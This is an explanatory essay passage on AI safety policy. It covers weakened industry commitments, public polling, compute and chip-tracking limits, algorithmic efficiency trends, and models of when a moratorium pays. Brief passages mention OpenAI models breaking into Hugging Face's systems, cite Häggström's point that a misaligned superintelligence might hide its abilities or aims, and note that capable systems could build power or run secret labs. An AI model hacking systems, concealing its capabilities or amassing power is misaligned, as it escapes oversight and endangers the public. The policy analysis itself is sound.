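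Limiting compute is the main alternative. When Anthropic published its three measurements, it noted that compute is one of the easier inputs to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The AI Futures Project, a research group, has proposed reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and setting a monthly ceiling on risk. Reserving a share for safety research brings back the problem of defining safety work. A fixed compute limit may also become less effective each year as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

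Some critics object to who is making these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic called for a slower race while it was winning. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models take business from them.

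These are good reasons to have governments and independent experts write the rules, but weaker reasons to reject the rules, since a company can benefit from a regulation that the public also needs. The New York law, for instance, exempts smaller developers, so it does little to protect the largest ones from new domestic competitors.

### What the public wants, and how much it cares

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. They preferred maintaining the rules by 80% to 9%, with large majorities in both parties. In an August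 2024 Pew Research Center poll, 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

Americans' concern about AI hasn't faded so far. Pew has repeatedly asked them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025.

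These answers show what people approve of, but not how high a priority it is for them. People in the Gallup poll chose between two statements, neither of which mentioned a higher price or China taking the lead. When Gallup asked Americans in an open-ended question in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, around 1% at most named anything to do with technology. Voters seem to feel much the same about disaster prevention, which they favour in surveys but rarely base their votes on.

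Campaigners on both sides are trying to change that. Leading the Future, a political group that prefers a single national standard to separate state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Greg Brockman, who a year later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits. By October 2026, supporters of AI safety were also spending heavily on election races (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Pandemic preparedness never had nearly this much campaign money behind it, though the money will last only as long as the donors stay interested.

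### Why some commitments weakened and others grew

Competition is the best-documented reason these commitments have weakened. All three leading companies cite their rivals' behaviour in their frameworks as a reason to do less. Competition is both a real pressure and a convenient excuse, and it has affected governments too. In 2022 France wanted the European Union's AI law to cover general-purpose models. By late 2023, after the founding of Mistral had given it a French company to protect, it was arguing for self-regulation.

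A new American government ended the 2023 executive order because it opposed the policy, much as opposition drove the recent attacks on American pandemic grants. Kraus explains that many Republicans had come to see "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. But the change in Washington can't explain everything, because France changed its position a year before Trump won.

The influence of lobbying is harder to separate from honest disagreement. One of Mistral's founders, a former French minister, warned that the European law "could kill Mistral", and he may have believed it. New York cut its maximum fine to a tenth of the original figure after companies objected, but some of the changes to the law also aligned it with California's, which makes it easier to comply with.

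Doubts about how the safety measures were designed mattered more than they did for most of the older precautions. Newsom's veto and Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds both arose because it is hard to tell in advance which models are dangerous. Colorado's governor, who signed one of the first major state AI laws in 2024, supported a federal block on such laws a year later. Better tests could remove some of these doubts, but they wouldn't remove competition.

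Forgetting explains almost none of what has happened to AI safety commitments since 2023, because AI has been in the news constantly. Several of the newest commitments, including OpenAI's pause and the White House accord, followed frightening events, which fits the panic half of the panic-and-neglect cycle. AI hasn't had a quiet year yet, so nobody can say whether neglect will follow.

Most of the commitments that grew require companies to disclose information, while most of those that shrank required them to pause or withhold models. California and New York both dropped a ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the reporting rules. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and began publishing more about risk. Disclosure is a light burden, so companies have less reason to fight it. It also gives outsiders evidence they can use to ask for more, but it reduces danger only if somebody acts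 on that evidence.

Three years can't establish a pattern that takes decades to show. A commitment with a 5% chance of ending each year survives three years with a probability of

0.95^3 ≈ 0.86,

and one with a 1% chance survives with a probability of 0.97. The same two rates lead to very different odds over 30 years, but three years is too short to tell them apart. The state laws are younger still. California's, the oldest of the three, will get its first new governor in January 2027.

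## Why the cost of restraining AI may rise over time

A commitment with a 5% chance of ending each year is unlikely to last for decades. Limits on AI could do worse, because they may become more expensive to keep. Their risk of collapse could then rise over time, whereas American government programmes tend to become less likely to be ended as they age. If an agreement to limit AI had a 5% chance of collapsing in its first year, and that chance rose by two percentage points every year, it would have about a 22% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 60% if the yearly risk stayed at 5%.

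### Extra safety work and restraint

The term "safety tax" covers both the cost of extra safety work and the cost of restraint, which are different. A developer doing extra safety work spends money on research, testing and monitoring while it keeps building more capable models. Restraint means building a more capable model later, or never. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic put into safety in July 2026 was extra safety work, and OpenAI's two-week training pause was restraint.

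Extra safety work could stay fairly cheap. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe. If the safe agent costs ten times as much and handles 1% of the tasks, the total cost is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09,

or 9% more than before. Using the safe agent for everything would cost 900% more. The saving depends on knowing in advance which tasks are dangerous, and companies and legislators have already found it hard to tell which models are. It also shrinks if a model can do serious harm during a task that looks harmless.

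When societies restrain AI, they give up the difference between the AI they could have had and the AI they have, and this difference grows for as long as the restraint lasts. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. If governments capped training runs at the size of today's largest, and the trend would otherwise have continued, developers could have used 5 times as much computing power as the cap allowed after one year and 125 times as much after three.

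A developer can restrain itself without anyone's agreement, but not for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of pauses, describes a leader that can stop for about 12 months before a rival that started six months behind overtakes it. A longer pause requires rivals to stop too, and if some of them are in other countries, it requires governments to agree.

### What makes restraint more expensive

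*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such an agreement could become harder to keep. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence. In the scheme he considers, governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips. They also restrict research that would weaken the limit, and check that other countries are doing the same. People could still use existing models, which would keep the cost down.

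Barnett lists developments that would make this harder and judges whether anyone could undo them. The main ones are:

| Development | Effect on restraint | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Training gets cheaper | The limit has to come down, so it affects more people | Almost impossible |
| AI chips spread to more owners and countries | Inspectors have more places to check | Difficult |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Governments have to control its use as well as training | Almost impossible |
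| Society comes to depend on AI | Limits threaten more jobs, services and investments | Difficult |
| AI companies gain influence | They can lobby harder against limits | Yes |
| Countries refuse inspections | No government can trust that its rivals are complying | Yes |
| More countries become leading developers | More governments have to agree | Difficult |

The spread of AI chips matters even if most of them stay in a few large data centres. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a quarter's sales would have about 98 times as much computing power as this quarter's, and 1% of them would have about as much as all the AI chips sold this quarter. A share that inspectors could safely ignore today might later be enough for a dangerous training run.

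Economic dependence on AI is a form of policy feedback that works against restraint. Dutch dikes gained defenders as people built homes behind them. With AI, data centre owners are counting on better models and businesses are reorganizing around those models, which gives both a reason to oppose restraint. Restraint would create few defenders of its own. Barnett allows that job losses or harmful uses of AI could turn the public in favour of it.

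The cost would also jump if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would then have to watch far more hardware. A country also couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

Rivalry between states is harder to forecast. Barnett thinks the United States and China could probably bring their allies into an agreement today. He thinks a war between the two countries, or a world with more independent powers, would make this much harder. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

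Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because nobody will recognize the point of no return until after it has passed. This argument warrants some caution because it would support acting early at almost any date. Some burdens of restraint could also ease as better monitoring equipment makes inspections less intrusive. But the first steps he proposes, such as tracking chips and preparing ways to monitor them, would cost little compared with restraint itself, so they could be worthwhile even if he is too pessimistic.

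### How quickly training gets cheaper

Cheaper training is the easiest of these developments to put into numbers. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips now, and that the computing power needed for that ability falls threefold every year. A training run of the same length then needs

100,000 / 3^5 ≈ 410 chips after five years, and 100,000 / 3^10 ≈ 1.7 after ten.

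A limit that affects a handful of companies today would have to cover many universities and medium-sized firms in five years and, in ten years, anyone who could buy two chips.

This calculation assumes that the threefold fall continues at the same pace for ten years, that each new technique helps small training runs as much as large ones, and that the limit doesn't slow research. It also assumes that chips don't improve, which favors the regulators.

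The result depends heavily on how fast the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The low estimate is based on models released between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure the rate at several levels of ability, and found a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

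If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a single chip is enough after ln(100,000) / ln(g) years.

| Yearly fall | Chips needed after five years | Years until one chip is enough | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3,125 | 16.6 | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 3 times | 410 | 10.5 | Models from 2012 to 2023 |
| 10 times | 1 | 5.0 | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 16 times | Less than 1 | 4.2 | MIRI's median |
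| 60 times | Less than 1 | 2.8 | MIRI's weighted average |

The bottom rows are hard to believe as forecasts of what one chip could do. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, so researchers fit these trends to a few uncertain data points. Epoch AI notes that individual estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives some support to the lower figures. Based on the price of running models, and after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, it estimates the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year.

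There are also two reasons to think progress would be slower under restraint. First, much of the past improvement probably came from better training data, some of it produced by more capable models. If nobody may build models above the limit, developers can't use them to produce training data. Second, some of the most important techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern design was 26 times as efficient as an older one, but only 6.3 times as efficient when both used a thirtieth of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that progress has mostly favoured large scales. The fall from 100,000 chips to several hundred is therefore more plausible than the fall from several hundred to two.

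#### Limits on research

Governments could also try to slow research that reduces the number of chips needed for training. Halving its pace would make the limit last twice as long. The number needed would then fall threefold every two years, so the same run would need about 6,400 chips after five years and 410 after ten.

A limit on computing power might itself slow research, because researchers need chips for experiments, but the evidence is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques behind two well-known models. Half of them could have been developed with no more than eight high-end chips, so Barnett doubts that such limits alone would slow research much. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Both can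 be right, because most of the gain seems to come from a few techniques. A strict limit might therefore prevent well over half of the progress even if it blocked less than half of the discoveries.

Direct restrictions on research would be more intrusive. Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would need some of them, and suggests that governments could track leading researchers and interview them about their work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, is warier. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he worries that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening.

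Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous development for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, mainly by controlling chips. He is much more doubtful that it could do so for decades. He calculates that if the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He expects research to slow during a pause, which would lengthen these times, while AI that does research itself would shorten them.

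### How long the tax might last

If the cost of restraint rises every year, it matters a great deal how many years of it people need. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and gives different reasons for each stage:

- Systems about as clever as people have limited ways to threaten humanity's survival. They would struggle to build up power of their own or to run a secret research laboratory on the scale needed.
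- Somewhat more capable systems could do both. This is also when AI is most likely to automate some kinds of research long before others. Capability research may come first, because progress in it is easier to measure.
- By the time strongly superintelligent systems arrive, earlier ones should have worked out most of the theory and practice of making them safe. Developers could then build systems that need little supervision.

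He isn't very confident in this picture. It depends on methods that work for one generation of AI also working for the next, and on safety research catching up before a disaster.

AI safety could instead turn out to be an ongoing problem, like computer security. Carlsmith's preferred form of restraint allows for this, because developers would have to show again at each new level of AI ability that they had met the safety standards, rather than rely on a single pause to solve the problem.

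Even a complete technical solution would need some continuing enforcement, because everyone has to use it. Engineers have long known how to make buildings resist fire, but cities still employ inspectors. If training gets as cheap as the calculation suggests, there would be more developers who might skip the safe method, so enforcement could cost more even as the cost of the method itself fell to almost nothing.

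The peak could pass quickly if AI progress stays fast. Safety spending would have to be very high for a few years, which is a different political problem from maintaining a moderate budget for thirty. Restraint during the peak reduces the danger but prolongs the peak. If a society slows development to a third of its former speed, a three-year peak lasts nine years, and the agreement to slow down has to last through two or three times as many elections.

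### Incidents, chip makers and better tools

Precautions against AI have some advantages over the older precautions, including that AI's failures are frequent and public. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the press reported it immediately, and METR published an independent investigation of how the models had behaved. Flood insurance sales took nine years to fall back to their earlier level after a flood. If concern about AI fades at a similar rate, a serious incident every year or two would renew it before it faded much.

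The philosopher Toby Ord thinks clearer evidence of danger could make an agreement between the United States and China more likely than most people assume. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarizes his argument that people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they will only have to look at what existing systems do. This works only if progress is gradual. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the warnings may come too late, and the leader may gain so much that it has little reason to stop.

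Incidents may also fail to alarm people. A company that contains each break-in within a few days could come to treat break-ins as normal, much as NASA did with burnt seals. The most dangerous systems may also be the least likely to give a warning. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligent AI might hide its abilities or aims (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*).

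A second advantage is that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using equipment and memory from a handful of suppliers, so governments have few places to watch. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than those already sold, and he notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. This gives governments more control than they have over most technologies, but only while dangerous training needs a lot of chips. That requirement falls threefold a year. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. If two chips were enough for dangerous training, controlling the factories would do little about the millions of chips already shipped.

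The third advantage is that AI, unlike a levee or vaccine stockpile, can help with research into its own safety. The value of this help depends on how much AI also speeds up capability research. If AI makes both ten times as productive, the balance between them doesn't change. If it makes safety research ten times as productive and capability research twenty times, a developer that kept the same split of resources would fall behind on safety. To keep up, it might have to double the ratio of safety resources to capability resources. The AI must also be trustworthy enough for people to rely on its results.

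AI tools reduce the cost of extra safety work more than the cost of restraint. AI could help inspectors verify an agreement, but more research can't make a government sign one. Carlsmith points out that restraint is an especially political problem whose success depends on decisions by people and institutions.

### When a moratorium is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the argument, made by many critics of restraint, that each country gains by racing whatever its rivals do. It models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to get there first, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is C.

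If its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing as well when

C ≥ W × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−B)) / 0.15 − 1.

P is a country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves its chances. If the two countries are evenly matched, P is 0.5, and if the winner takes everything, W is 1. In the version where both have a fairly clear idea of what it takes to win, B is 1.5. With these values, the formula gives about 1.6. A second formula, for a country whose rival is racing, gives about 8.9.

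Each country's best choice therefore depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be:

- If C is below 1.6, it races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it wants to do the same as the other. Both pausing and both racing are stable, and trust decides which one happens.
- If C is above 8.9, it pauses even if the other races.

A government that believed a catastrophe would kill everyone could easily put C above 8.9. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with simpler numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead alone and 10% if both sides go slowly. Rushing then gives you a 50% chance of a world on your terms, while going slowly gives you a 90% chance of a shared one. Going slowly is better if the shared world is worth more than about 56% as much to you as a world on your terms.

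These arguments show that a race isn't inevitable, but they require both governments to believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't will race regardless. The countries also have to be fairly evenly matched. If the leader would win 80% of the time, it will agree to a mutual pause at almost any value of C, but the laggard will agree only if C is at least 3.1.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing also has only one downside, a worse chance of beating a rival that races. If both countries pause, they remove all the risk, and one of them still wins the full prize despite the delay. If the delay reduced the prize's value by a tenth, the threshold for two evenly matched countries would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0. A longer pause would raise the threshold further.

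Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, Biden's executive order and the new safety institutes. Some of this evidence has aged badly, since Trump has revoked the order. Much of the rest concerns American opinion and says little about what Chinese leaders believe. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

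The model also covers a single decision, while a moratorium requires governments to make the same decision repeatedly. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and mention four-year presidential terms as a complication. If each of two governments has a 5% chance per year of changing its mind, the chance that both still want the agreement after ten years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Self-interest could start a moratorium, but it would last only if later leaders in both countries reached the same judgment.

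### The case against prolonged restraint

Some restraint should weaken over time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If a safe one raised average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, people alive today would live longer on average even if building superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 is 42.

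He favors delaying launch as long as safety research reduces the danger quickly enough. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is between a few months and several years.

As a simplified example, suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe but would eliminate some other yearly risk if it went well. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the danger from AI falls by more than that other risk. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death for people alive today at 2.5%. Carlsmith uses 0.75%, and 0.1% for threats to humanity as a whole, such as engineered pandemics.

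| Risk that waiting prolongs | Best delay if research removes a quarter of the remaining danger each year | Best delay if it removes a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Death of people alive today, at 2.5% a year | 3 years | None |
| Death of people alive today, at 0.75% a year | 7 years | 6 years |
| Other threats to humanity, at 0.1% a year | 14 years | 45 years |

With these numbers, restraining AI for several decades makes sense only if safety research is slow and humanity's long-term survival matters most. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and expects the case for waiting to hold for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

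Häggström objects to the premises behind the short delays. Bostrom's analysis deliberately covers only people who already exist, while many people also care about those who come later. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. These are serious objections to basing policy on Bostrom's figures, but waiting would still have a downside, and a majority could decide that it had waited long enough.

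Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. A pause could drive development into military programmes or less careful countries, require a dangerous amount of state control, or turn into a permanent ban that nobody intended. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends.

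This last danger is uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. When the developer resumes, it moves through the later dangerous stages faster and spends less time in each. An early enough pause can therefore reduce the total risk even if researchers learn nothing from it, while a late one adds to it. But this result assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the risk per month. If risk rises more steeply than speed, even an early pause could increase the total risk.

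The danger might also turn out to be smaller than people feared, and relaxing the limits would then be the correct response to the evidence. But restraint makes that evidence harder to get, because years without an accident are little evidence about models that nobody has built. Researchers can learn something from existing models, but Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once they can study a system that is ready for use. He would therefore develop such a system quickly, then pause before releasing it widely.

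Barnett would instead stop before anyone trains such a system, because other countries couldn't be sure afterward that every copy was under control. Bostrom's plan depends on a few developers keeping a finished system secure while they study it, and on rivals being willing to wait. Under Barnett's, governments would have to maintain a limit that becomes harder to enforce each year, with less evidence about what they are preventing.

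Carlsmith's repeated safety reviews are a compromise that lets governments relax restraint without abandoning it. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's evidence in confidence, much as aviation regulators do. This is harder between rival countries. To show that its next model is safe, the United States might have to reveal its most valuable methods to an international body that included Chinese staff, and China would face the same problem in reverse. If neither is willing, the agreement has no trusted way to approve new models, and a government that thinks the limits have become too strict can only accept them or leave the agreement.
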